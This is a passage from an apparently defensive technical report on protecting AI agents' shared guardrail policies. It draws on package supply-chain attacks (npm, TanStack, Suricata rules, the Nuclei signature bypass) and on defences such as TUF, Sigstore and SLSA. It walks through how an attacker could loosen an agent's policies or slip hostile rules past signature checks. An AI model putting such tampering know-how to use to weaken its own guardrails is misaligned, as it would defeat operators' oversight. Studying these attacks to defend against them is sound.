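For a project with 20 packages this comes to about −0.27, or 23% fewer such links, and for one with 2,000 packages about +0.12, or 13% more. He and colleagues put the turning point at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large. Pinning can backfire because npm shares one copy of a package, where it can, among everything that needs it. If a project pins version 1.2.0 and one of its dependencies needs 1.3 or later, npm installs both, and the second copy can bring in further packages.

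The title overstates the study's findings. The study tested pinning only for direct dependencies, and it recommends that applications freeze all direct and indirect dependencies in a shared lockfile, which only 44% of the GitHub projects had. It also simulated neglected pins, which makes pinning look worse than it would for a team that updates its pins every month.

The turning point probably doesn't apply to guardrail configurations, because a chain of five policies is tiny by comparison and policy software merges the files instead of installing duplicates. The other two findings do apply. Pinning the top file doesn't stop its parent files from changing, and a pin that nobody maintains keeps known flaws in place.

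He and colleagues also simulated what would happen if only a few influential packages pinned and reviewed their dependencies. When 100 well-chosen packages did so, the average reach of a malicious update fell by 30%. It fell by 76% when those packages could pass their complete list of pinned versions on to their users, which npm doesn't currently allow. Similarly, the owner of a widely inherited policy could protect every organisation that inherits it by pinning and reviewing the policy's own parents and publishing the hashes.

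### Waiting before accepting a new version

Some evidence supports the delay of a few days that PyPI suggests. Nesbitt (2026) recounts in *Package managers need to cool down* that William Woodruff, who promoted the idea in November 2025, looked at ten supply chain attacks and found that in eight the attackers had less than a week before somebody stopped them. A seven-day delay would therefore have blocked most of them. The sample is small, however, and can't include undiscovered attacks.

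Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has offered such a delay since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories by the end of April 2026. The most common setting was seven days, and none of the 135 had dropped the delay entirely. The study didn't test whether the delay prevented any attacks. Dependabot now waits three days unless a project opts out.

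Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that delaying updates works only because people who don't wait get hacked first, and that if everyone waited, nobody would report the attack. This is overstated for software packages, since scanners check new releases anyway. The objection is stronger for policies, because a malware scanner would not flag a refund limit of $50,000. A delay on policy updates is therefore useful only if somebody reads the changes in the meantime.

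A delay also doesn't protect against a moved tag. It applies only to new versions, so a job that already uses the tag v1.2.0 runs the new content immediately. Dependabot can also misjudge the age of a release. Nesbitt points out that it measures an action's age by the date of the commit behind its tag, and the Trivy attackers had copied dates that were years old. Policy software should pin the hash it has accepted and count the delay from the day it first received a new hash, regardless of the file's date.

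### When an urgent rule doesn't arrive

Pins and delays hold back good updates too. If the maintainers of a shared blocklist add a rule against a newly discovered attack, an agent pinned to an earlier version doesn't get it. Publishing the rule may even put that agent at greater risk, because attackers can read the list too.

Package tools make exceptions to the waiting period. Dependabot lets security updates skip it. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the delay when the installed version has a published security advisory. Hex's approach is the better model for policies, because an attacker who controls a new version could label it urgent. Policy software could also let updates skip the wait if they only add deny rules or lower limits. An attacker could still use that exception to block tools the agent needs, but not to loosen its rules.

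Attackers can also keep an urgent rule from reaching an agent. In a rollback attack, they serve an older policy as if it were current, and in a freeze attack, they keep serving the version the agent already has. An ordinary signature check catches neither attack, because the maintainers signed those files.

The Update Framework (TUF), a published design for secure software updates, addresses both by dividing signing among four roles. Each role can require signatures from several keys.

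| Role | What it signs | Where its keys belong |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The size and hash of each policy file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online, signing automatically at short intervals |

Every signed list has a version number and an expiry date. An agent's software would check for a new policy as follows:

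1. It starts with a trusted root list that came with the software and fetches newer ones in order. Each must have a number exactly one higher than the last and enough signatures from both the old and the new keys. The newest must not have expired.
2. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the version number has gone down or the expiry date has passed. If the number is unchanged, there is nothing new to fetch.
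3. It fetches the snapshot, which must match the timestamp and pass its own signature and expiry checks. No targets list may have a lower version number than before or have disappeared.
4. It fetches the targets list and checks it against the snapshot in the same way.
5. It downloads the policy file and accepts it only if the size and hash match the targets list.

Suppose an attacker who controls a mirror serves last month's files, all correctly signed. The old timestamp has a lower version number than the one the agent already holds, so the software rejects it in step 2. If the attacker instead keeps serving today's timestamp, and the maintainers have made timestamps valid for one day, step 2 fails tomorrow and the software reports a possible freeze, although the attacker can still block the update.

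TUF leaves the response to the application. For most agents it makes sense to keep the last valid policy and alert someone, but an agent that can move large sums should probably stop. A newly installed agent has less protection against rollback, because it has no earlier version numbers to compare and must rely on expiry dates. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can prolong a freeze until the snapshot expires, but can't add a policy. A bad policy that an authorised person signs by mistake will pass every check.

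The frequent timestamps are also a burden. If automatic signing is down for longer than a timestamp lasts, every agent reports a freeze. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these "heartbeats" the most controversial part of the design, because they address a narrow threat. They are easier to justify for a blocklist that changes weekly than for a refund limit that changes once a year.

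### A bad policy withdrawn on day 2 and a fix on day 10

Suppose the retailer's agents run version 1.2.0 of a shared policy. On day 0 the maintainers publish 1.3.0, which mistakenly raises the refund limit to $50,000. On day 2 they withdraw it by republishing the old rules as 1.3.1, because software that guards against rollback may refuse a return to 1.2.0. On day 10 they publish 1.4.0, which blocks a new attack.

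| Arrangement | Time under the bad policy | Time without the urgent rule |
|---|---|---|
| No pin, hourly checks | About 2 days | Up to 1 hour |
| Hash pin, reviews on days 5, 12 and 19 | None | 2 days |
| Hash pin, reviews on days 1, 8 and 15, and the reviewer misses the error | 7 days | 5 days |
| Seven-day delay on every update | None | 7 days |

Agents without a pin get the bad limit almost at once, but they get both corrections quickly. With weekly reviews, the outcome depends on the day of the review. A reviewer who looks on day 5 finds 1.3.1 and never has to judge the bad version, while one who looks on day 1 has to spot the extra zeros. If that reviewer accepts 1.3.0, the pin keeps the $50,000 limit in force until day 8, six days after every agent without a pin has recovered. If the review day is random, the chance of encountering the bad version is two in seven. Subscribing to the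 maintainers' withdrawal notices would shorten the time a bad limit stays in force.

The seven-day delay avoids the bad policy even if no one reviews it carefully, because the maintainers withdraw it on day 2. But the delay also leaves the agents open to the new attack until day 17, the longest gap of the four. An exception for updates that only add restrictions would admit 1.4.0 on day 10 and still block 1.3.0, because raising a refund limit loosens the policy. The exception wouldn't help if the urgent fix removed a faulty deny rule that was blocking every legitimate refund. Someone would have to review and approve that change by hand.

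## What signatures did in two npm compromises

A hash pin reveals that a file has changed, but not whether the new version came from the usual publisher, which a signature can help establish. npm made signed build records generally available in September 2023 (Sigstore, 2023, *npm's Sigstore-powered provenance goes GA*). Two later attacks on popular npm packages show how much protection these records give. In July 2025, attackers used a phished maintainer's account to publish versions that probably had no such record. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions, each with a valid record from the project's own release system.

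### How Sigstore ties a file to a build job

Traditional signing requires the publisher to keep a private key for years, and a thief can copy it. Sigstore, a free service that the Linux Foundation supports, reduces this risk by using a new key for each signing. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) describes a similar system, Open PubKey, which Docker uses for its official images.

Suppose an invented publisher, Policyworks, releases the retailer's refund policy through an automated job on GitHub. Signing and checking the file takes five steps:

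1. GitHub gives the job a token, which is a short-lived signed statement of the repository, workflow file and branch that the job belongs to.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the job's identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
3. The job computes the file's hash and signs a provenance attestation that contains the hash, the source commit and the build workflow. It then discards the private key.
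4. The job enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. The time of the entry shows that the job signed while the certificate was valid, so users can still check the signature years later.
5. The retailer's software computes the hash of the file it received and checks it against the attestation. It also checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. Finally, it compares the identity in the certificate with the one the retailer expects.

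For the refund policy, the expected identity could be:

```
repository:  github.com/policyworks/support-refunds
workflow:    release.yml
branch:      main
```

The last comparison is easy to leave out, but the other checks give little protection without it. Anyone can create a GitHub repository and get a genuine certificate for it, so an attacker's version of the refund policy can carry a valid signature. The retailer should also get the expected identity from a source other than the registry, because an intruder there could change both the policy and the identity. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025), a design for a catalogue of AI agents, includes this comparison in its checks on agent records, though it makes signed provenance optional.

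Publishers can use Rekor too. Policyworks can watch the log for signatures made under its identity and investigate any it didn't expect. But the log doesn't block a harmful release, and it helps only if someone watches it.

### What SLSA levels 2 and 3 add

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produced it. The SLSA specification therefore grades build systems by level:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
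|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | A hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance | The service also isolates builds from each other and from its signing keys |
| Whom users have to trust | Every developer who can influence the build | Whoever runs the build service |
| Example of an attack it stops | A stranger passes off a package as built from someone else's repository | One build plants altered files in a cache that another build uses |

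On GitHub, a project can reach level 3 by running its build through a shared workflow instead of writing its own. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Neither level covers whether the source code is safe.

### A shared configuration published from a phished account

The package in the July 2025 attack, eslint-config-prettier, resembles a shared guardrail policy more closely than most software. ESLint checks JavaScript code against a list of rules, and Prettier formats the code. The package is a ready-made configuration that turns off the ESLint rules that could conflict with Prettier. It had about 30 million downloads a week.

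On 18 July 2025, a user noticed versions of eslint-config-prettier on npm that the project didn't seem to have released, according to SafeDep's *eslint-config-prettier Compromised*. No change in the project's source code explained them. The next day, the maintainer disclosed that attackers had used a phishing email to gain publishing access to his npm account. They also published malicious versions of four other packages. The account could publish packages with about 180 million weekly downloads in total.

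SafeDep compared one malicious version, 9.1.1, with the release before it. The attackers had added an install script and a Windows program file, and edited the package's manifest so the script would run. On Windows machines, the script started malware that could steal files and credentials. The formatting rules were unchanged, though an attacker with the same access could have altered them instead.

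Public advisories listed four versions as malicious, but one of them was harmless. The security company JFrog reports in *eslint-config-prettier Hijack* (2025) that the attackers edited the manifest of version 10.1.6 but didn't include the script or the malware. NVD still lists the version with the other three. JFrog's correction matters to a team deciding which machines to clean, because installing 10.1.6 didn't infect them. The correction doesn't justify continuing to use the version, which the maintainer never approved.

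### Whether required provenance would have exposed it

A rule that required provenance would probably have exposed all four versions, including the harmless one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied an optional setting in pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, that blocks any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Earlier releases of eslint-config-prettier had provenance, so the setting flagged all four versions when Santos-Grueiro replayed the attack. Because npm has removed those versions, Santos-Grueiro had to infer from the circumstances that they had no provenance. The setting wasn't available to users at the time, since pnpm introduced it four months after the attack.

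Whether a version passes also depends on which earlier releases the rule considers. Some users wanted pnpm to compare a version only with others in the same major series, so that maintainers could patch old series by hand. With that change, versions 8.10.1 and 9.1.1 would have passed. An attacker who controls the publishing account can choose the series with the weakest history.

pnpm's rule is also weak because it checks only that provenance exists. The attackers could have built the package in their own repository and attached a genuine attestation from there, and pnpm would have accepted it. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI, and applied pnpm's rule to both registries. The rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence of this kind. A user who required provenance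 from the project's own repository and workflow would have been better protected.

Provenance would have helped with eslint-config-prettier, where waiting one day would have kept out none of the attack's four releases. That wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases overall, and waiting seven days would have kept out 40. But the same provenance rule applied to PyPI missed LiteLLM's malicious releases of March 2026, because LiteLLM had published no earlier attestations for comparison.

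npm also signs every release with a key of its own, but this signature wouldn't have exposed the attack. It shows that a file came from npm, and npm adds it to whatever an authorised account uploads. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) draws the same distinction between proof of who built a package and proof of which registry distributed it. A user who sees only that a package is "signed" doesn't know which of the two has been established.

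### Malicious TanStack releases with valid attestations

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages, 84 in all, within about six minutes (OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026)). The same campaign hit guardrails-ai that night, and in both attacks the malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages.

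The damage spread to companies that used the packages. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, later received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

The TanStack compromise happened because untrusted code reached the trusted build, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of Tanner Linsley's account for TanStack. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it. That job shared a cache of downloaded packages with the job that publishes releases, and the outsider's code left altered files there. About eight hours later, maintainers merged two unrelated, harmless changes. Each merge started the release job, which loaded the altered files. The code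 in them took the job's identity token and used it to publish the malicious versions.

The attacker didn't steal an npm password or edit the release workflow. A malicious commit appeared under the address of TanStack's repository. According to OSV's advisory, the attacker needed only a fork to do this, because GitHub also serves commits from forks under the original repository's address. This is a better explanation than SafeDep's, which was that the attacker must have had write access to the repository.

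The token was genuine, so the certificates Fulcio issued for it were genuine too. The attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch. A user who made every check in step 5, including the identity comparison, would still have installed the malware.

An outside researcher reported the attack less than half an hour after the last malicious version appeared. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. The maintainers couldn't delete most of the versions because npm doesn't let a project withdraw a package that others depend on. They marked the versions as deprecated and waited for npm to remove them. Linsley says the wait left people able to install them for hours longer. A policy registry needs a faster way to withdraw a release, since agents may fetch new rules every few minutes.

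InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports a debate among developers about npm's "trusted publishing", which lets a project's release job publish without a stored password that attackers could steal. However, anyone who takes over the job can publish every package tied to it, and Linsley adds that nobody has to approve the individual releases. npm has since added staged publishing, an option which requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. If TanStack's job had been allowed only to stage releases, the malicious ones would have waited for approval.

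Attackers have used valid provenance again since then. In August 2026, they published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid attestations (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026). A month later, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another package with valid provenance.

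This route is still unusual. Santos-Grueiro examined 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages and found that 119, or about 3%, came through the project's own trusted publisher. The share may grow as more projects stop using stored passwords, leaving attackers fewer to steal.

### The dispute over level 3

Many reports described the malicious TanStack packages as having SLSA level 3 provenance. The monitoring company StepSecurity did so in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, and argued that provenance confirms which release system produced a package but not whether that system was working as intended. If level 3 packages can contain malware, level 3 looks like weak protection.

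The SLSA project replied that the attestations were genuine but the level was wrong. npm's provenance reaches level 2, which doesn't require builds to be isolated. At level 3, a build must not be able to alter another build's cache, reach the secrets used for signing, or influence a later build. The TanStack attacker did all three. According to the project, a build service that met level 3 would have blocked the attacker's route through the cache.

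The reply is right about the cause, but StepSecurity's general point still holds. By SLSA's own account, an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can produce provenance that meets expectations. SLSA's levels also don't cover the unsafe job that ran the outsider's code.

The reply doesn't help users much either. TanStack's legitimate releases came from the same build system, so anyone who required level 3 would have had to reject those too. Security companies also got the level wrong, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better. Policy software could reduce the confusion by keeping its own list of build services that meet level 3, instead of leaving each user to judge.

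### What a signature on a policy file proves

A valid signature shows who published a policy and that it is intact, not that its rules are safe. If Policyworks raises the refund limit to $50,000 by mistake, all of Sigstore's checks will still pass. The table compares this mistake with other ways in which the policy could go wrong:

| What happens to the refund policy | What a full signature check finds | What would catch it |
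|---|---|---|
| A thief with the publisher's registry password uploads a looser version | No attestation | A rule that requires one |
| The thief attaches an attestation from another repository | A valid signature with the wrong identity | An identity check |
| Untrusted code alters the policy inside the release job | Nothing wrong | Build isolation or an independent rebuild |
| One maintainer merges a harmful edit without review | Nothing wrong | A source-review attestation |
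| The author and the reviewer both miss two extra zeros | Nothing wrong | A test of the rules, or a limit set elsewhere |

Independent rebuilding is the most promising addition for policy files. A rebuilder builds the same source on separate machines and compares the result with the published file. This can be difficult with ordinary software, because two legitimate builds of the same source often differ in small details. A policy is usually plain text that the release job copies unchanged, so the retailer could compare the published file's hash with that of the reviewed file in the repository. The same comparison would have exposed both npm attacks, because the malicious packages contained files that weren't in the projects' source: an install script in eslint-config-prettier and a 2.3 MB program in the TanStack packages. The comparison wouldn't expose a harmful edit merged into the source.

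A **source-review attestation** covers that gap. The latest version of SLSA defines signed records of how a change entered the repository, including who was involved and whether it met the review requirements. The retailer could refuse any policy change that lacked a second person's approval. This would stop a maintainer, or a thief with one maintainer's account, from loosening a rule alone. It wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the maintainers had merged only legitimate changes.

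An **alert on failed builds** would have worked against the TanStack attack because the malware happened to break the project's tests. Both release jobs failed and skipped their normal publishing step, but the packages appeared on npm anyway. According to the times in Linsley's account, the first job reported its failure eight seconds after the first malicious versions appeared. SLSA suggests that an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. But an outsider reported the attack within half an hour, so an alert would have saved the maintainers less time than that unless npm had also acted sooner. A more careful attacker would have left the tests intact and triggered no alert.

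An identity check is still necessary, because without it a signature from anyone would pass. It also takes the least work of these controls, since the retailer only has to record the expected repository and workflow once and update them when the publisher changes either.

Even with these controls, someone still has to read the rules. The AGNTCY design lets several parties, such as the publisher and an auditor, each sign the same record. A company's security team could sign only policies it had read and tested, and the company's agents could require the team's signature as well as the publisher's. Such a scheme doesn't need Sigstore, which has only a limited role in Microsoft's proposal for signed policy bundles.

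SLSA describes a related arrangement for organisations that can't check every attestation themselves. A trusted verifier examines the evidence and publishes one signed summary, which everyone else checks instead. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of agents, but the verifier becomes another upstream source whose mistakes reach every agent.

### How often users verify signatures

Many packages have no provenance to verify. Among npm packages that release regularly, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51% of popular ones and 26% of a random sample. A user who required it for everything would therefore have to give up about half of the popular packages. Across several registries, 10% of packages that had ever published a stable release with this kind of evidence later published one without it.

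Even when a package has provenance, users usually have to start the check themselves. npm's *Viewing package provenance* gives a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, for checking packages after they are downloaded. By then an install script may already have run, as one did in both attacks.

Few direct figures exist on how many people run such checks. The closest is Santos-Grueiro's count of projects that use pnpm's optional setting, which found 4,516 public repositories belonging to 2,645 owners. Private repositories would add to that, but the number is tiny for a registry whose most popular packages have hundreds of millions of downloads a week. Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations, note that earlier surveys and measurements found both the adoption and the quality of software signatures to be low. *Why Johnny Signs with Sigstore*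 (2025) reports interviews with another 13 practitioners about how usable the tools are. These samples are too small to establish how often people skip verification, though the interviews can explain why they do.

False alarms give users a reason to turn checks off. With pnpm's setting on, 16 of npm's 1,000 most downloaded packages failed to install at their latest version. Fourteen of those failures were caused by one release, a 2023 security fix for the semver package that a maintainer had published by hand for users of an older series. pnpm warned of a possible takeover and blocked it.

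Users responded by making exceptions. More than a third of the repositories with the setting exempted at least one release, and 994 named that semver version. Exempting one reviewed version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which removes the protection from every future release. When attackers took over the popular package axios in March 2026, one of their malicious versions followed a legitimate hand-published release in the same series. Anyone who had exempted all of axios to install the legitimate release would also have allowed the malicious one.

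An overly strict identity check causes similar trouble. Sigstore's certificate includes the branch or tag that a build used, and many projects build each release from a new tag. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raised an alert whenever any part of the identity changed, and it flagged 76% of packages with two or more releases signed this way. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 14%. For projects that maintain several release series on separate branches, Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow, accepting any tag, and still checking the branch.

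Policy software could avoid some of these problems because it has far fewer files to check than npm does. It could automatically verify every policy before loading it, and pin the expected repository and workflow from the start. A publisher who sometimes releases urgent rules by hand would need a way to sign those releases. Otherwise the retailer's staff would probably exempt the publisher altogether, as pnpm's users did.

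## Shared intrusion-detection rules that could run code

A signature shows who published a policy but doesn't limit what the policy can do once an agent loads it. Users of Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic for attacks, have faced the same problem with downloaded detection rules. Until June 2023, a rule from a hostile source could overwrite files or execute a script on the machine running Suricata.

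### How Suricata users get their rules

Suricata runs on a machine that can see a network's traffic, known as a sensor. It compares the traffic with its rules and raises an alert when one matches, or blocks the traffic if the operator has set it up to do so. This invented rule raises an alert when any machine looks up a particular web domain:

```
alert dns any any -> any any (msg:"Known malware domain";
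  dns.query; content:"bad-site.example"; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

Suricata users often call such rules "signatures", but they have nothing to do with cryptographic signatures.

Organisations used to take their rules from one reputable supplier, such as Emerging Threats, and add a few of their own. *Closing a Suricata Supply Chain Attack Vulnerability* (Leblond, 2023) describes how this changed as more suppliers appeared. Many users now combine rule sets from several websites and from community platforms such as MISP, where organisations share threat information. They learn about more attacks this way but know less about who wrote each rule.

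Most of this downloading goes through a tool called suricata-update. OISF's *Suricata Update Documentation* (2025), the manual from the non-profit foundation that develops Suricata, explains that the tool fetches the free Emerging Threats rules by default. Users can enable other sources from an index that OISF publishes, or add any web address. The tool then works in five steps:

1. It downloads the rules from each source.
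2. It applies the user's own filters, which can switch rules on or off or turn alerts into blocks.
3. It merges everything into one file.
4. It runs Suricata in test mode on that file.
5. If the user has configured it to, it tells the running copy of Suricata to load the new rules.

These steps do little to verify that the rules are genuine. The tool looks for a checksum (a hash) next to the rules, but the manual describes this only as a way to avoid downloading an unchanged file again. In a 2023 log posted in *Warning HTTP error 404 when updating rule sources*, the tool couldn't find a checksum for one source, printed a warning and downloaded the rules anyway. Even a matching checksum would prove little, because it comes from the same source as the rules. The manual mentions no cryptographic signatures on rules, although OISF signs Suricata's own source code. The test in step 4 catches rules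 that Suricata can't load, but a malicious rule with correct syntax passes.

### The two flaws fixed in June 2023

Researchers at Stamus Networks, which sells a security product built on Suricata, found that rules could do more than many users realised. OISF fixed both problems in Suricata 6.0.13, released on 15 June 2023.

One flaw involved datasets, which are lists of values such as domain names. A rule can look up a value in a dataset and save new values to a file named in the rule. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-35852* (2023), an attacker who controlled an outside source of rules could use that filename to write elsewhere on the sensor's disk. Julien notes in *datasets*, an entry in OISF's bug tracker, that only the permissions of the Suricata process limited these writes. If Suricata ran with full administrator rights, a rule could overwrite almost any file.

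The other flaw involved Lua, a small scripting language that rule authors use for checks too complicated for a pattern. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-35853* (2023), an attacker who controlled an outside source of Lua rules might be able to run Lua code on the sensor. Leblond explains that these scripts had no sandbox, so they could write files and use the network with Suricata's permissions. Only copies of Suricata with Lua support were at risk, but some Linux distributions, including Debian, built it in by default.

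The dataset flaw was a bug, whereas Suricata's developers had deliberately given Lua scripts this freedom. This choice was reasonable when rules came from one trusted supplier and the user's own staff. It became dangerous as users added rules from sources they knew less about, even though the code had not changed.

OSV lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 for the Lua flaw. That score is based on an attacker needing no special access, but the attacker must first control a source that the victim uses, so the attack is harder than the score implies. Neither advisory reports a real attack. Signed rules would have protected users from an intruder on a download server, but not from a hostile supplier.

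### Turning risky features off

Version 6.0.13 disables Lua rules unless the operator sets `allow-rules` to true. It also rejects dataset filenames that point outside the expected folder unless the operator permits them. Another setting, `allow-write`, controls whether rules may save datasets. OSV's wording suggests that saving is off by default, but Leblond and OISF's changelog describe the setting as a way to turn saving off. An operator who wants no rule to write files should therefore turn it off explicitly.

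For users who couldn't upgrade at once, Ish, in *datasets*, published a filter that made suricata-update disable any rule with a suspicious file path.

The new settings apply to the whole program. Because suricata-update normally merges all sources into one file, a team that enables Lua for one of its own rules also enables it for every supplier's rules, unless it filters those out. In April 2023, two months before OISF's fix, Stamus gave its customers a "source sanitization" option that restricts dangerous features separately for each source. The option is on by default, and users switch it off for their own rules and their most trusted suppliers.

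### A sandbox for Lua and its flaws

Suricata 7 disabled Lua rules by default. Suricata 8 turned them back on but runs them in a sandbox. According to Suricata's *Lua Scripting for Detection*, sandboxed scripts can't open files, load extra packages or use the operating system's functions. The sandbox also limits the instructions and memory each call can use. Suricata's *doc*, the change that first documented the sandbox, gives the limits as 500,000 instructions and 500,000 bytes. Operators can lift these restrictions.

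The sandbox lets people use scripts without fully trusting their authors, but only as long as it has no holes. In May 2026 OISF fixed 16 vulnerabilities in Suricata, an unusually high number that it attributes to AI-assisted analysis. At least four of them concerned the power of a hostile rule:

- A Lua rule might have escaped the sandbox in versions 8.0.0 to 8.0.4, according to SUSE's *CVE-2026-45770*.
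- Suricata didn't enforce the sandbox's memory limit on new allocations, as OISF's *lua* records.
- A rule could still overwrite files outside the permitted folder, so the 2023 repair had been incomplete (Cybersecurity Help's *Path traversal in Suricata* (2026)).
- A rule with no script in it could corrupt Suricata's memory while Suricata was loading it (OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45761*).

The first two flaws could not affect anyone who had Lua rules turned off, which SUSE recommends unless the rules are needed. A sandbox is a good compromise for people who need outside scripts, but everyone else is safer with Lua rules disabled.

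OISF rated the third flaw's severity as high, while Cybersecurity Help rated it as low and described the attacker as a privileged user. The lower rating makes sense if only trusted colleagues can supply rules, but the higher one is the better guide for a team that downloads rules from strangers.

Ish (2026), in *suricata-update*, reports that a malicious rule archive could make the update tool itself write a file outside the rules folder. This happened before Suricata loaded the rules, so Suricata's own limits did not apply. If the test run then failed, the tool could restore the old rules but would leave the file in place. If the tool ran with administrator rights, an attacker could use the file to take over the machine. OISF's manual lists running the tool with those rights as an option but recommends using a group with narrower permissions.

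Version 1.3.8 of the tool determines each file's actual destination and refuses to write outside the rules folder, according to the patch reproduced by Debian (2026). Any agent that unpacks downloaded policies faces the same risk. The program that fetches them should also run with as few permissions as possible.

### When the checker and the program read a file differently

Nuclei, an open-source scanner, tests computer systems for known weaknesses using community-written templates. Some templates run commands on the user's own machine. To keep out malicious ones, Nuclei checks each template's cryptographic signature. According to Wiz's *Breaking the Chain*, this was the only way to validate templates.

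From version 3.0.0 until the fix in 3.3.2, an attacker could bypass Nuclei's signature check, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-43405 Detail*. One part of Nuclei verified the signature and another read the template to run it, and SecurityWeek reports that the two interpreted the same file differently. The cryptography was sound, but an attacker could add harmful content that Nuclei ran and the checker left out of its calculation, so the original signature stayed valid.

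Wiz reported the flaw on 14 August 2024, and Nuclei's developers released a fix three weeks later. Wiz published the details in January 2025. Wiz runs its own copy of Nuclei in an isolated environment, which limits the damage if a malicious template gets past the check.

Policy software must execute exactly the bytes it verified. A loader for the retailer's refund policy could do this by reading the file into memory once, checking the signature over every byte, and parsing those same bytes. Keeping the signature in a separate file helps, because the loader then doesn't have to remove anything from the policy file before checking it. The loader also shouldn't reopen the policy from disk after the check, since someone could have replaced it in the meantime.

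Policy reviewers can run into a similar problem. If a file sets the refund limit twice, a reviewer's tool might show $500 while the agent's software applies $50,000, and the signature would be valid for both readings. A loader should reject files that set the same value twice or are otherwise ambiguous.

### How Falco signs its rules

Falco, an open-source tool that watches servers and containers for suspicious behaviour, distributes rules more securely than Suricata. The Falco project publishes rule sets, and plugins that extend Falco with code, in the kind of registry companies use for container images. Users install them with a program called falcoctl. CNCF (2024), the foundation that hosts Falco, says falcoctl can also restore an earlier version if new rules cause false alarms.

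*How we Sign and Verify Falco Plugins and Rules*, by Giovagnoli and Guerra, describes how falcoctl installs a rule set. Falcoctl looks up the rule set's name in an index file, which gives its location and the identity that should have signed it. It then fetches the rule set's hash from the registry and uses Sigstore to check that the expected identity signed that hash. If the check succeeds, falcoctl installs the content with exactly that hash, so nobody can swap the files between the check and the installation. Otherwise, it stops. Falcoctl has run this check by default since version 0.6.1, whereas npm users have to run a separate command.

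An intruder who replaces a rule set in the registry can't produce a valid signature for the new version. Giovagnoli and Guerra also list the remaining risks. If an attacker gets a harmful change merged and released, the project's release job will sign it. Someone who alters the index can change both the download location and the expected signer. The system also depends on GitHub, which hosts the source code, the release jobs and the registry.

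The identity check could be stricter. In the published example, the index accepts a signature from any workflow on any branch of the project's plugins repository. If it accepted only the release workflow, someone who could run only other workflows there couldn't produce a valid signature. Users who don't want to rely on the index can verify a signature with Sigstore's own tool, using an identity they have recorded themselves.

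Falco once bundled all community rules, but now includes only those it classes as stable. Users have to opt in to specialised and experimental rules. However, CNCF notes that falcoctl can periodically check for new versions and install them automatically, which would also spread a harmful rule quickly.

### Guardrail formats sorted by power

Suricata's trouble came from rules that looked like patterns but could do much more. Guardrail configurations for agents vary in the same way, and a loader should restrict each kind according to the damage it can do:

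| Format | Example | Damage a hostile file can do | What to refuse from an outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | Blocked websites, approved packages | Permit something harmful or block something necessary | New allow entries, entries that match everything, very large files |
| Pattern rule | Block any command that mentions a credentials file | The same, and slow the agent down with a costly pattern | The above, patterns that take too long to run, any file path to write to |
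| Policy language | Ask a human if a customer's refunds this month exceed $500 | The same, and read or send data if the language allows it | The above, access to files, passwords and the network, unlimited time or memory |
| Program | Guardrails Hub validators, Claude Code hooks | Anything the agent's user account can do | Everything, unless someone has reviewed that exact version |

Allow entries are treated cautiously in the table because an outside supplier rarely needs to grant permissions. A shared blocklist can work with deny rules alone. The local team can also choose what happens when a rule matches, as suricata-update users can. It can start by sending matches to a human instead of blocking them outright, so that a mistaken rule doesn't stop the agent's work.

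A file path can make a simple rule much more powerful. For example, a policy format might let a policy name the file where blocked actions are recorded. That would recreate Suricata's dataset problem, so the operator should choose the file's location instead.

Suricata 8's sandbox is a good model for policy languages, but the designer also has to decide what happens when a rule reaches its time or memory limit. An intrusion detector may be able to skip that rule and carry on. An agent about to pay a refund should refuse the payment or ask a human, because skipping the rule would let the payment through.

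Programs are the hardest to restrict, because many useful validators need to call another model or read a company database. A team that has to accept a validator from outside should pin its hash, run it separately from the agent, and give it only the data and network access it needs. This would limit the harm from a malicious validator, though the validator could still approve messages it should reject.

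A loader has to judge a file's power from its contents, as Microsoft's proposal for signed policy bundles does, because an attacker could label a program as a plain list. It also needs separate limits for each source. The retailer's might look like this:

```
company-security-team:  lists, patterns, policy language, reviewed programs
compliance-partner:     lists, patterns, policy language
public-blocklist:       lists and patterns, deny rules only
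```

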